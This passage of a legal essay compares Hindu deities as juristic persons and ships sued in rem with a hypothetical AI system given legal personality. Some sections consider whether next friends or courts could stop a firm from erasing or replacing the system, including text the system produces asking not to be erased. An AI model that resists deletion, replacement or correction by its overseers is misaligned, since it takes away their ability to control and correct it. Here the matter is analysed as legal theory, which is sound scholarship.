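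Pradyumna's side had argued that the idol was personal property, which Mutty Lal had left to Jadulal in his will, and that Jadulal, as its owner, could require it to stay in the hall permanently. When the judges in Calcutta pressed this point, counsel accepted that Jadulal could equally have thrown the idol into the river. (Worshippers there put clay festival images into the river every year, but this was a permanent family idol.) The Privy Council refused to treat the idol as a "mere moveable chattel", meaning an ordinary portable possession, and denied that its custodian could destroy, degrade or injure it.

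In an earlier case, from 1890, a court had allowed a family to give its household idol to relatives. This could suggest that the family owned the idol, but Shaw thought the family had acted in the idol's interest rather than disposed of a possession, because the idol's land no longer earned enough to pay for the worship, the whole family agreed to the transfer, and the relatives could continue the worship.

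Shaw read the deed itself as a gift of the prayer hall to the idol, not as a disposal of the idol, though he admitted that the clause against removal made this reading difficult. He relied on an 1889 decision that a deity, or the people who speak for it, need not take advantage of a gift. The idol could therefore own the prayer hall and still be kept somewhere else.

The Privy Council then held that the idol's will about its location "must be respected". The shebait was to express that will, provided he managed the worship properly and did not obstruct the family members who took part in it. But a shebait's decisions were the only evidence of what the idol wanted, so its will could change every April, when a new year of worship began and another of the three brothers took his turn. In practice the judges asked whether the shebait had behaved properly, and described a proper decision as the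 idol's.

Shaw saw that this was a weak safeguard if the managers disagreed. The brothers had been fighting over their own rights, and nobody represented the idol, although the outcome might affect it. Nobody had represented the women of the family either, who could not be managers but had a right to join in the worship. The Privy Council set aside both lower courts' judgments and sent the case back. It advised that the court in Calcutta should appoint a disinterested next friend for the idol, bring the women into the case and draw up a scheme for the worship. *The Times* published a leading article on the case, but according to *The Personality of an Idol*, a 1927 article by P. W. Duff, it does not seem to have interested English lawyers.

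### A worshipper against the manager

Ordinarily only the shebait, who manages the deity's property, can sue on the deity's behalf, which is a problem when the shebait is the wrongdoer. A next friend, someone else who sues for the deity, helps only if the dispute reaches a court.

In January 1942 the manager of a temple in Kanpur sold a house belonging to its deity for 10,000 rupees. He took no steps to get it back, so in 1946 a worshipper called Yasodanandan, who had been helping him run the temple, sued as the deity's next friend. The lower courts found that the sale hadn't benefited the deity and that the price was too low. The buyer took the case to the Supreme Court of India, arguing that only the shebait could bring the suit.

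Chief Justice Subba Rao (1967), in *Bishwanath And Anr vs Shri Thakur Radhaballabhji & Ors*, rejected that argument. He held that when a deity's manager (shebait) leaves it "in the lurch", somebody with an interest in the worship may represent it for that case. He reasoned that a manager who has sold the property will rarely sue to recover it, since he would have to admit his own default. A worshipper could have him removed and wait for a new manager to sue, but by then the deity might have suffered irreparable loss. Two High Courts had insisted on that longer route, and Subba Rao held that they were wrong.

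This is a much stronger check than anything in the law of wholly owned subsidiaries. Yasodanandan had no shares and could not expect a dividend, and the manager couldn't forgive himself on the deity's behalf. But it was slow and expensive. The final judgment came 25 years after the sale, and to recover the house the deity's side had to repay the full 10,000 rupees within two months of the trial court's order. It received only 1,400 rupees, plus 45 a month until the handover, for the years without the house.

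### The comparison with a child

Subba Rao wrote that an idol is in the position of a minor, and lawyers often call a deity a perpetual minor. Medieval English judges had already treated a church as an infant so that it would not lose its land through its guardians' negligence. The comparison with a minor explains why a deity needs a representative and why that representative can't take its property for himself, but it doesn't fit deities in other respects.

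A deity can lose land through the passage of time, even if it is compared to a child who never grows up. In many legal systems, someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner, but the law usually gives a child extra time to object after growing up. In Macmillan's case of 1937, a family goddess did not get unlimited time on this basis. Two brothers had dedicated land in Calcutta to her in 1888. In 1904 their relatives agreed in court to cancel the dedication and divide the land, and nobody appeared for the goddess. Satya, a boy of three whose mother acted for him, was among those who gained. His half-brother Pulin later raised 53,000 rupees by mortgaging parts of his share. When the lenders tried to collect, Pulin's son sued in the goddess's name to recover all the land.

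The courts held that Pulin and his uncle could not gain title against the goddess by occupying her property, because they were her shebaits. But Satya had never been a shebait, so twelve years of open possession made him the owner of half the temple house and half the shebait's house next to it. He was a child for almost all of that time. The goddess lost this property even though a deity is supposedly a perpetual child. In an earlier case the Privy Council had allowed extra time to recover a deity's land, but only because the shebait had been under age.

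Indian courts have not been entirely consistent on whether a deity's status as a perpetual minor protects its property from claims based on long occupation. CaseMine's *The Juristic God and the Earthly Trespasser* says the courts have decisively rejected this defence, but Supreme Today AI summarises a judgment in which a court accepted it.

The comparison also fails on benefit. Lauri, the baby with an inheritance, can enjoy his money, and when he grows up he can demand to know what Maria did with it. In *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (1956), the Supreme Court of India denied that an idol has any beneficial interest in its property. An idol can't use, enjoy or protect the property. The court held that the true beneficiaries are the worshippers, because the donor's aim is to give people somewhere to worship, not to benefit God.

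The case shows why it matters whether those worshippers are the public or only the founder's family. Sheo Ghulam, a childless villager, had built a temple and left it his land. After his death, his nephew took control and claimed that the temple was private and that outsiders had no right to interfere. A distant relative sued to establish that it was public. The Supreme Court of India ruled that it was, partly because Sheo Ghulam had no children to benefit and had put two men from outside the family on the managing committee. If the temple had been only for the family, the villagers would have had no say in how the nephew ran it.

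### Image, god or purpose

Courts managed for decades without settling whether the legal person was the stone or metal image, the god it represents, or the religious purpose for which the donor gave the property. The Supreme Court finally had to decide in an income tax dispute.

In 1899 Ram Kristo Naskar of Calcutta left property to two deities and appointed his two adopted sons as their shebaits, or managers. For many years tax officials taxed the sons as trustees. When the sons showed there was no trust, an official taxed the deities as "individuals" who would pay through their shebaits. The sons replied that an individual meant a human being. Justice Mukharji (1963) began his High Court judgment in *Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Jogendra Nath Naskar And Anr* by remarking that people were calling India's gods tax-dodgers, though the shebaits were said to be the real culprits. In the Supreme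 Court, Ramaswami held that a deity that could own property, collect rent and sue for it could also pay tax on that rent.

He held that the legal person was the idol as the embodiment of the donor's spiritual purpose. He compared this with the late Roman Empire, where a founder could create a new owner just by dedicating property to the poor or the sick. He rejected the idea that the image itself becomes a person when priests consecrate it in a ceremony meant to give it life, and he denied that God, or any supernatural being, could be a person in law.

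This answer avoids some odd results. If the image were the person, a thief who melted it down would destroy the temple's owner. If God were the person, temples would be hard to tell apart on Ramaswami's view that Hindu images symbolize a single Supreme Spirit. But the Supreme Court of India has quoted a settled rule that each deity holds its property in its own right, even when two deities share a manager. Kurki, who denies that idols are legal persons, would describe the arrangement similarly, as people running a foundation.

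Many believers would not accept an analogy between deities and companies. Open's *The Eternity of the Deity* objects that companies and ships are legal persons for commercial convenience, whereas a deity's personality has a religious basis. Some judges have also been reluctant to separate the deity from the idol. The Caravan's *False Idols* contrasts the purpose theory with the view of a High Court judge who saw no difference between deity and idol.

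*Courting the Divine* (2024), a conference paper, makes the broader criticism that no Western theory of legal personhood can justify the Hindu deity's position. The theories used to explain companies do fit deities badly. Under the fiction theory, the state creates the legal person, but a Hindu founder can endow a deity without a charter or registration. The aggregate theory would reduce the deity to its worshippers, but they can't vote to sell the temple and share the proceeds. Real entity theory requires an organisation behind the name, and a household idol may have little more than a family that takes turns looking after it. The purpose theory fits best, but it leaves out the deity that worshippers believe they are serving.

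Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that making an idol a legal person gives rights to the community behind it. He thinks this works differently in a dispute within one community than in a dispute between two, such as the one over the temple site at Ayodhya. In the Mullick case, a dispute within one community, everyone wanted the worship to continue, so treating the idol as a party helped protect relatives who had no share in the management.

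### Private managers and state boards

The doctrine has not stopped managers from taking or selling temple property. In 2007 the Supreme Court compared people who take the temple property in their care to fences that eat the crops. In Madhya Pradesh, the state government ordered officials to delete priests' names from the ownership records of temple land because priests had been selling it. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2021, reasoning that the deity owns the land and the priest only manages it. But it did not let the state list its district officers as managers of temples the state did not own.

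Governments have often taken over the management of deities' property. In Shah (1969), a deity sued to recover a temple that the ruler of Bharatpur had built, and by the deity's own account its shebait was a paid employee of that princely state. Chaudhary, who compares former princely states, suggests that dealings between governments and temples are more ambiguous in the north than in the larger southern states, which modernised their administration earlier. The biggest official managers today are in the south, including the Travancore Devaswom Board in Kerala, which runs about 1,250 temples.

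A state board that manages a temple can't pass it on to heirs, but it can spend the temple's money on other things. In August 2025 the Madras High Court cancelled orders by the Tamil Nadu government to build wedding halls with the funds of several temples. The government planned to rent out the halls, which the court held was not a religious purpose. In December 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals by cooperative banks in Kerala that had failed to return a temple's deposits. The Chief Justice remarked that the money belonged to the deity and that a bank could not rely on it to survive.

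The most serious recent allegations concern the Travancore board itself. In 2019 it let a private sponsor take gold-covered plates from Sabarimala, its best-known temple, for replating, and recorded them as copper. In October 2025 the Kerala High Court ordered a special police team to investigate missing gold, and the police later arrested two former presidents of the board. The arrests don't prove guilt, and court cases can't show how common theft is, since honest managers rarely appear in them. But the cases do show that a public body that replaces a family as manager still needs an outsider who can check its accounts.

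### The deletion dispute with the firm as shebait

Suppose a legislature gives the AI system the legal position of a Hindu deity, with the firm as its founder and shebait. The 2 million dollars would belong to the system, but the founding deed would decide how much the firm could take. Under an absolute dedication, the firm could draw reasonable pay and would have to spend the rest on the system's assigned purpose. Under a partial dedication, the firm might owe only the system's running costs and keep the rest, much as it could with a subsidiary. A firm short of money might also make a sham dedication to keep the system from its creditors.

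The firm would have a weaker case for erasing the system. By the reasoning in the Mullick case, a custodian may not destroy what is in its care, even if the custodian is also the founder. The power to sell in case of need would not justify erasure, because a system that earns 2 million dollars can pay for its own storage. If that income stopped, the family that gave away its idol in 1890 would be a good model, and the firm would have to look for someone else willing to run the system.

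A customer who relied on the system could probably sue as its next friend, as Yasodanandan did for the deity in Kanpur. But the buyer in that case could return the house after 25 years, whereas an erased system could not be returned. The rule would be of little use unless the firm had to give public notice before deleting a system, so that someone had time to ask a judge to stop it.

It is also unclear whose decision would count as the system's will. An idol cannot contradict its shebait, but an AI system might produce text requesting that the firm not erase the system. Under the Privy Council's approach, the firm could express the system's will as long as it managed the system properly. A disinterested next friend could put the text before a judge, who would still have to decide whether the text reflected anything the system wanted.

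Replacing the AI system is a harder problem. At Puri in eastern India, priests periodically carve new wooden images of the god Jagannath and bury the old ones, most recently in 2015. The worship continues and the deity keeps its land. If the legal person is a purpose, the firm could similarly install a newer model under the same name and erase the old one. The customers would have their service, the legal person would still have its 2 million dollars, and no one would have a reason to sue. If the old system had welfare interests, it would have lost everything even though the legal person still existed.

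## Hindu deities in court: Ayodhya, Sabarimala and the limits of a deity's rights

In most of the temple disputes described so far, both sides accepted the deity and argued about its property. The best-known modern case was between Hindus and Muslims, over about 1,500 square yards of land in Ayodhya, a town in northern India that many Hindus believe to be the birthplace of the god Rama. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood there until a crowd demolished it in 1992. The Muslim side had its own claims to the land, so the judges had to decide how far a deity's legal personality could affect the rights of people who did not worship it.

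### Four claims to one site

After riots in 1856 and 1857, the colonial government divided the site with a wall of brick and railings. Muslims were to use the inner part, where the mosque stood, and Hindus the outer courtyard. On the night of 22 December 1949, fifty or sixty people broke into the mosque and placed idols of Rama under its central dome. A magistrate then put an official in charge of the inner courtyard. Two or three priests were allowed in to serve the idols, while the public had to stay behind the railings.

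Four lawsuits eventually reached the Supreme Court:

| Year | Who sued | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Gopal Singh Visharad, a Hindu worshipper | To pray near the idols |
| 1959 | The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order that claimed to be the shebait | To manage the site as a temple |
| 1961 | The Sunni Central Waqf Board and nine Muslim residents | A ruling that the site was a public mosque, and removal of the idols |
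| 1989 | A next friend, on behalf of the infant Rama and of his birthplace | Title to the site, and an order against interference |

The next friend in 1989 was Deoki Nandan Agrawal, a retired High Court judge. He was also a vice-president of the Vishva Hindu Parishad (VHP), a Hindu nationalist organisation campaigning for a temple on the site. In 2010 the High Court in Allahabad awarded the Muslim side, the Nirmohi Akhara and the deity's side a third of the land each. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India decided the appeals unanimously in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019).

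### Who could sue for the infant Rama

The Nirmohi Akhara objected that only a shebait may sue for a deity, unless the shebait has acted against the deity. In the Kanpur case, a worshipper had sued for the deity because the manager had sold the deity's house. The Akhara said it had not acted against the deity in any such way.

The Supreme Court accepted the general rule but found that the Akhara had not proved the continuous management that would have made it a shebait. Since the deity had no lawful manager, a next friend could sue. The judges added that if someone contests a next friend's good faith, the court should examine it. They rejected the argument that a deity, as a perpetual minor, can sue at any time, but held that the 1989 suit was not too late, partly because the earlier Hindu claimants had been pursuing their own rights rather than the deity's.

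However, the idols had some protection long before the deity became a party. In January 1950 a judge ordered that nobody should remove them while Visharad's case continued, although Visharad was suing only for his own right to pray. The 1989 suit added a claimant that could own the land. Visharad wanted access and the Akhara wanted management, but neither had asked for a ruling that the god held title.

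The Supreme Court readily recognised the infant Rama as a juristic person. Even Rajeev Dhavan, the lawyer for the Waqf Board, accepted this. No founder had formally given the site to the idol, but the judges thought that centuries of worship showed a purpose worth protecting, and they treated this purpose as the legal person. They relied on older cases in which the purpose existed without the image. In one, a man left property for the worship of the goddess Kali, and the gift was valid even though nobody consecrated her image until four years after he died. In another, a flood washed away an idol in Bengal, and the men who held land in return for serving it refused to serve its replacement. The High Court in Calcutta held that both the endowment and their duties had survived the flood.

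The Supreme Court of India also quoted a Madras judge who said in 1904 that the law could equally have made the community of worshippers the owner. Judges chose the idol because people already spoke of it as a person, which makes the deity's personality look like a convenient way to protect the worshippers. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that an object "cannot express any will", even after the law makes it a person, and that it represents the interests of human beings. This departs from the Mullick case, where the Privy Council wanted to respect the idol's will.

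### Why the birthplace was not a legal person

Agrawal's second claimant was the land. K. Parasaran, one of the lawyers for the deity's side, argued that God has no fixed form, so worshippers don't need an idol. He said they treated the birthplace as divine, and the path they walked around it marked its boundaries. His colleague C. S. Vaidyanathan distinguished land that a deity owns, land where a deity lives and land that is itself a deity. He put the birthplace in the last group and argued that nobody can possess a legal person, so the mosque's long presence gave Muslims no claim to the land. He also argued that a court could not divide the site, as the High Court had done, because that would destroy the deity.

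Dhavan replied that the land would then be better protected than the idol. An outsider can dispute an idol's title, or acquire its property through long occupation, as Satya did when he gained half of a goddess's temple house. If the land were the deity, an outsider could do neither, because the worshippers' sincere belief would defeat every rival claim before a judge looked at the evidence.

The judges agreed with Dhavan on this point. Courts had made idols legal persons to protect gifts, not to put land beyond the reach of ordinary property law. Making the land a legal person would have extinguished the Waqf Board's claim without anyone having to show that the claim was bad. It would also have favoured religions that can regard land as a god.

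The lawyers for the deity's side had cited a 1931 Privy Council case about a hill near Madura in southern India. Hindus walked around the hill in worship, and there was a mosque at the top. The temple won ownership of the unoccupied parts of the hill, but the hill did not become a legal person. The Supreme Court of India thought that owning the hill and treating it as a person were incompatible, because "no person can own a deity as a juristic person". This is the strict division between persons and things that Kurki criticises, and it is hard to reconcile with a company whose shares belong to a parent company. For deities, however, it fits the rule that a shebait manages but does not own.

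The fear about rival claims is strongest when a judge creates the new legal person on the basis of one side's belief. A legislature could make land a legal person and preserve existing leases, mortgages and rights of way in the same statute. Nobody had offered the Ayodhya judges such a compromise, and the deity's lawyers wanted personality for the land because it would bar the other side's claims.

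### Who controlled the site afterwards

The infant Rama still won the whole site. The judges treated the deity's personality and its ownership of the land as separate questions. They decided ownership by comparing the evidence of Hindu and Muslim worship and possession, and found the Hindu evidence stronger. They also held that the break-in of 1949 and the demolition of 1992 had been unlawful. According to *The Ayodhya Dispute in India* (Rai, 2019), they ordered that Muslims receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque, and gave the central government three months to plan a trust to hold the disputed land.

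The government set up a fifteen-member trust in February 2020. Parasaran, who had argued the deity's case, was one of the members, and the Nirmohi Akhara received a seat because the Supreme Court had said it should have a role. The trust's general secretary was a senior leader of the VHP, whose vice-president had spoken for the deity in 1989, so the VHP gained a large part in running the deity's property.

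Singh analyses the property rights at stake as a positional good, something people value partly because others do not have it, such as a front-row seat. This may explain why the 2010 division satisfied nobody, although each side would have had room to pray.

It also bears on whether a contested next friend protects the deity or a faction. In Kanpur, the next friend fairly clearly protected the deity, because the worshipper was only trying to undo the manager's sale. In Ayodhya, both the Akhara and the VHP would have kept up Rama's worship, so the deity's assigned purpose gave the judges no reason to prefer either one. An idol also has no welfare interest that could help them decide between the two. The choice of speaker mostly determined which Hindus would control the site. A next friend is a good remedy when a manager abandons the deity's purpose, but a poor way to choose between rivals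 who would both carry it out.

### A god's privacy and women's rights

Lawyers also tried to extend a deity's rights at Sabarimala, the hill temple in Kerala. Its god, Ayyappa, is celibate in the tradition of his worshippers, and the temple's managers did not admit women and girls between the ages of 10 and 50. Members of an association of young lawyers asked the Supreme Court to end the ban. A lawyer defending the ban replied that Ayyappa was a legal person with a constitutional right to privacy, which women of that age would violate by visiting him against his will.

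In September 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by four votes to one. According to The Federal's *Sabarimala case* (2026), the majority ruled mainly on the grounds that Ayyappa's devotees were not a separate religious denomination with its own constitutional protection, and that excluding women violated their freedom to practise their religion. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who sat on the Ayodhya bench a year later, addressed the privacy argument in a separate opinion, holding that a deity may be a juristic person for limited purposes under ordinary law without having constitutional rights.

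His conclusion seems right even for someone who takes Ayyappa's celibacy seriously. The god's wishes reached the court through people who supported the ban. If those wishes had constitutional force, a temple's managers could present any of their rules as the deity's right and set it against worshippers' rights. The women who wanted to enter were also worshippers, and so among the true beneficiaries of the deity's property.

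The 2018 ruling led to large protests and more than 50 petitions for review. On 14 November 2019, five days after the Ayodhya judgment, a five-judge bench voted three to two to refer wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Nine judges began hearing the case in April 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Nine-judge SC bench reserves verdict in Sabarimala reference*, much of the argument was about whether judges should decide which religious practices are essential to a faith, a test that one judge called elitist. Hearings ended on 14 May. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reported in late November that the judges had not yet ruled, though one of them had hinted at a decision before 18 December.

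None of the seven questions is directly about whether a deity has constitutional rights, so Chandrachud's view may stand whatever the nine judges decide. One question is whether someone outside a religious group can challenge the group's practices through public interest litigation. During the hearings, Justice B. V. Nagarathna suggested that a non-believer should not be able to. A strict rule of this kind would protect believers from hostile outsiders, but it could also leave a mistreated member with nobody to bring a case if the other members were afraid to.

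### A stolen bronze in London

Courts outside India have also had to decide whether to recognise a legal person of this kind. In 1976 a labourer in Pathur, a village in Tamil Nadu, dug up a bronze of the god Shiva near a ruined temple. He sold it, and it passed through the art trade to London. The Bumper Development Corporation bought it there in good faith in 1982 from a dealer who had supplied a false history. The Metropolitan Police seized the bronze, and the company sued to get it back. The Indian government and the state of Tamil Nadu joined the case, as did the temple itself and a sacred stone that villagers had put back in it.

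The Court of Appeal decided the case in 1991. The summary of *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* explains that a temple in England could not have sued in its own name, because English law gives legal personality only to corporations and similar groups of people. Lord Justice Purchas saw a "formidable conceptual difficulty" in hearing a claim from a building. But Indian law recognised the temple as a legal person, and the judges let it sue as a matter of comity, the respect courts show to other countries' laws. The temple won, and the bronze went back to India.

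The decision suggests that a legal person created in one country can use the courts of another, even if the second country would never have created it. An AI system with legal personality at home might similarly be able to recover stolen property abroad. But comity has limits. The temple only wanted its stolen property back, as any owner would, so an English judge could accept the claim without enforcing an unfamiliar right against local people. Foreign courts would probably be more reluctant to recognise an AI system's personality if a company used it to avoid paying local victims.

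### From idols to AI inventors

Some writers have used the Ayodhya judgment to argue that an AI system could be a juristic person. Ganguli (2024) does so in *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'* to solve a problem in patent law. In 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a device for attracting attention, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Patent offices or courts in Europe, Australia, Britain and the United States refused to accept a machine as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. Ganguli argues that the Ayodhya judgment gives Indian authorities a sufficient basis to recognise such a system as a juridical person, which could then be both the inventor and the applicant.

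The judgment does help him in one respect, because the judges said that the law could in theory give personality to anything, even an abstract idea, if this served a purpose. An Indian High Court had already extended the deity cases to the Ganges in 2017, although the Supreme Court soon suspended the order. But the Ayodhya judges also said that a new legal person should have only the rights needed to fix the problem that led to its creation. With idols, the problem was that dedicated land needed an owner other than its managers. It is less obvious that AI inventions lack a suitable owner. In 2021 a German court was willing to let Thaler name himself as the inventor with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, though the same court rejected that solution in a related case two years later.

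The argument also has a gap, because making DABUS a juristic person might allow it to own a patent without allowing it to be the inventor. Companies are juristic persons and own many patents, but they still have to name human inventors. The Australian judges who ruled against Thaler held that only a natural person can be an inventor under their statute.

Even if that problem had a solution, Thaler might not like the result. He told the British patent office that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. If DABUS had a deity's legal status, nobody could own it. Thaler would be its manager, the patents would belong to DABUS, and he would have to spend the royalties on whatever purpose the law had assigned to it. Ganguli also suggests special rules for AI inventions, which seems simpler because a legislature could decide who owns the patent without creating a new person.

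S. M. Solaiman rejected the comparison with idols in *Legal Personality of Robots, Corporations, Idols and Chimpanzees* (2017), before the Ayodhya judgment. Writing mainly about industrial robots, he examined the reasons for treating companies and idols as persons and concluded that robots do not meet the requirements. If the objection is that a robot cannot exercise rights or perform duties for itself, it would also exclude idols, which rely on human managers to do both. He also thought that proposals for robot personality aimed to free makers and users from liability for the harm robots cause, which is a more persuasive objection. Courts gave idols personality to restrain the people who controlled them, so a statute that gave it to robots to release manufacturers from liability would have the opposite effect.

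### The deletion dispute with rival next friends

Suppose again that the AI system has the legal position of a deity and the firm is its shebait. The firm wants to erase the system, and two outsiders ask to be the system's next friend. One is a group of customers who want the service to continue. The other is a charity whose members believe the system dislikes the work and want it stored safely but not run.

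The firm would argue, like the Nirmohi Akhara, that only the manager can speak for the system. It has a better claim to be the manager than the Akhara had, but a manager who plans to destroy what is in its care has probably lost the right to object to a next friend. The judge would then choose between the customers and the charity. If the system were an idol, the customers would have the stronger case, because they want its assigned purpose to continue. But the deletion dispute assumes that the system also has welfare interests, so the charity could be right even though it would end the service. The judge would need evidence of what is good for the system, beyond either group's enthusiasm.

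A more modest first step would be an order like the one of January 1950. A judge could forbid the firm to erase the last copy until the case was over, without first deciding who represented the system. The customers could ask for this order in their own names, as Visharad did. If the case lasted as long as the one in Ayodhya, somebody would have to keep paying for storage after the system's income stopped.

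Legal personality might not protect the system from the legislature. If judges followed Chandrachud, the system could own money and sue the firm but would have no constitutional right to life. Parliament could pass a law allowing firms to erase old systems, and no next friend could challenge it by invoking that right.

The court's refusal in the Ayodhya case to make the birthplace a legal person is relevant to banks that hold an AI system as security for a loan. If a statute made the system a person that nobody could own or sell, the bank would immediately lose its security. It would then either demand repayment or stop lending to firms that build such systems. The legislature could avoid this by preserving the bank's rights under existing loans, but the bank could then still sell the system, now a legal person, if the firm failed to pay.

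The 2 million dollars would give both groups a reason to want to be next friend, particularly if the winner could expect to become the manager, as the VHP's leaders largely did in Ayodhya. A court could reduce this incentive by barring a successful next friend from managing the system or its money. It would then have to find a manager whom neither group had chosen and who did not answer to the firm.

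## Ships sued in their own name

Admiralty courts, which hear shipping disputes, let people sue a ship by name so that they can reach property to satisfy their claims, whereas Indian courts treat a deity as a legal person mainly to protect property from the people who manage it. A ship can do a great deal of damage in a port and leave within hours. Its owner may be a company on the other side of the world, so the ship is often the only asset a claimant can reach.

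Lawyers call a lawsuit against a person an action in personam and a lawsuit against a thing an action in rem. Corcione (2013) notes in *Bring the vessel to court* that countries with a civil-law tradition have only the action in personam. A French court can still seize a ship, but it does so as it would with any other property of a debtor.

### From the collision to the sale

Suppose a cargo ship worth $10 million runs into a pier and causes $9 million in damage. Its owner, a foreign company, also owes the crew $1 million in wages and a fuel supplier $5 million. The claims total $15 million.

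The pier's owner and the crew each have a maritime lien, which is a claim secured on the ship itself. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Argentum Exploration Ltd v Republic of South Africa* (2024), a lien arises automatically when the event that causes it occurs. It binds anyone who later buys the ship, even a buyer unaware of the collision, and it ranks ahead of a bank's mortgage. English law allows maritime liens for only a few types of claim, chiefly collision damage, wages and salvage (the rescue of property at sea). The fuel supplier therefore has no lien in England, only a weaker statutory right to bring an action in rem. In the United States, the supplier would usually have a lien, but it would rank behind the other two.

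The claimants start the case by fixing a copy of the claim form to the outside of the ship. They can also ask the court to arrest the ship, which means a marshal forbids anyone to move it. The case can go to judgment even if the owner is abroad and has not been served with papers.

The owner can now appear in court to defend the ship or stay away. Most owners are insured by mutual associations called P&I clubs, which usually promise to pay any judgment in return for the ship's release. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tisand (Pty) Ltd v The Owners of the Ship MV "Cape Moreton"* (2005), for example, a marshal arrested a ship over 224,000 dollars of damage to a cargo of zircon sand. The court released it three days later, after the owner's club gave a conditional promise to pay.

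If nobody offers security and the claimants win, the court sells the ship. The claims then move from the ship to the sale proceeds, and the buyer takes the ship free of them. Without this clean title the price would be much lower, because an unknown creditor might have the ship arrested again at its next port.

The table shows what happens to the claims in the example if the owner has $8 million of other property in the country. It leaves out court costs and any statutory cap on the owner's liability.

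| Court | What the owner does | Paid from the ship | Paid from other property | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stays away | 10 million | Nothing | 5 million |
| English | Appears | 10 million | 5 million | Nothing |
| American | Stays away | 10 million | Nothing | 5 million |
| American | Appears only to defend the ship | 10 million | Nothing | 5 million |

The crew and the pier's owner receive their full 10 million in every row, so the fuel supplier bears any loss. In England, an owner that appears in court to defend the ship becomes personally liable, and the claimants can enforce the judgment against its other property. American procedural rules let an owner limit its appearance to defending the ship, although some American courts have allowed personal judgments against owners that did not state this limit. In either country, claimants can also sue the owner in personam if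 a court has jurisdiction over it. If only the ship is sued in England, an owner whose debts exceed the ship's value may do better to stay away and lose the ship.

### The ship as wrongdoer

Lawyers have explained this procedure in two ways. Under the personification theory, the ship itself has done wrong and owes the damages, whatever its owner did.

The Malek Adhel, an armed American brig, left New York in 1840 on a trading voyage to Mexico. On the way, its captain attacked several ships. The owners had not known about or approved the attacks, but a federal statute allowed the government to confiscate a vessel used for piracy. The Supreme Court upheld the confiscation in 1844. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that the law treats the ship as the offender because this is often the only adequate way to suppress such attacks or compensate the victims. The owners got their cargo back because the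 statute did not cover it.

English law also confiscated guilty objects on land. Under the law of deodands, a cart or horse that caused someone's death was forfeit to the Crown, until Parliament abolished the rule in 1846. American governments still bring cases against cars, cash and houses. If the law treats the thing as the wrongdoer, judges can easily overlook the innocent people who will bear the loss. In 1996 the Supreme Court relied partly on the old ship cases when it let Michigan confiscate a car that Tina Bennis owned jointly with her husband, who had used it to meet a prostitute without her knowledge. Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeiture cases in 2000.

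The clearest example of personification in a collision case is the US Supreme Court's *The China* (1868). The steamship China was leaving New York for Liverpool in July 1863 when it sank a brig, the Kentucky, near Sandy Hook. New York law required foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot, and the pilot's gross mismanagement caused the collision. The China's owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a pilot the law had forced them to take.

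The shipowners would have won in England, where judges excused a ship in the charge of a compulsory pilot because they held that a ship could not be liable if its owner was not. The US Supreme Court held that the ship's liability came from maritime law, not from the ordinary rules about employers and employees, so it did not matter who had chosen the pilot. It also reasoned that a pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship, so if the ship were not liable, the victims of the worst accidents would have the least chance of compensation.

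Parliament ended the English defence by statute in 1913. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1901 that the owner of a ship under a compulsory pilot was not personally liable under the ordinary law of negligence, so an American claimant could win against the ship after losing against its owner. Corcione quotes another American judgment of the period, in which a ship is a "mere congeries of wood and iron" before its launch and acquires a personality when it touches the water.

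### The ship as a way to reach the owner

On the procedural theory, the owner is the real defendant, and arresting the ship just puts pressure on the owner to come to court. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes was also sceptical of the ship's personality in *The Western Maid* (1922), which concerned three vessels that had been in collisions while the US government owned or chartered them. Nobody could sue the government over the collisions at the time. The victims argued that the ships themselves had been at fault, so liens had attached to them immediately and became enforceable once the ships left public service. Holmes replied that a ship's personality is a fiction created by law, and that it would be strange to use a legal fiction to impose a liability that the law had refused to recognise. Three justices dissented.

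The British House of Lords went further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998. As Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd* recounts, a fire broke out in a hold full of munitions bound for India. The crew threw part of the cargo overboard, and the rest allegedly suffered heat damage. The cargo's owners sued the shipping company in India for the missing part and won about £7,200. They also brought an action in rem in England, claiming about £2.6 million for the whole cargo. A British statute barred them from suing the same party again on the same claim after winning abroad, so they argued that they had sued the company in India but were suing the ship in England.

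The Lords rejected this argument. They called the personification theory an outdated fiction and held that the company was the defendant in both cases. The cargo owners lost their £2.6 million claim.

Corcione doubts that the decision justified such a radical change, especially because it left maritime liens out of consideration. The victim of a collision can have the ship arrested even after it is sold to someone who had nothing to do with the collision. It would be odd to describe the arrest as a way of making the buyer answer for a debt, since the buyer never owed one. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court still described a lien claim as a claim against the property itself, whoever owns it. It said that only weaker statutory claims, like the fuel supplier's, are really directed at the owner.

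The difference matters when an owner sells the ship before anyone sues, because a claimant with a maritime lien, such as a collision victim, can still proceed against the ship. In 1886 the House of Lords dismissed a claim by people who had advanced money for a ship's supplies, because the ship had changed hands and they had no lien. The owners of the zircon sand had the same problem. The company liable for the damage had sold the Cape Moreton ten days before they sued, and the Federal Court of Australia held that they could not proceed against the ship, even though the Liberian register still listed the company as its owner.

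Neither theory fits all the rules. The procedural theory cannot easily explain why a lien survives a sale. The personification theory implies that anything open to an action in rem is a person, and that includes things hardly anyone would call persons. In the 2024 case, a salvage company sued 2,364 bars of silver that it had recovered from a ship sunk by torpedoes in 1942. The company lost because South Africa owned the silver and was immune, not because silver cannot be a defendant. Being able to appear as a defendant is therefore not enough to show that something is a legal person, but an American ship may just about count as one in the wide sense, since it can owe damages that its owner does not owe.

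### Liability without protection

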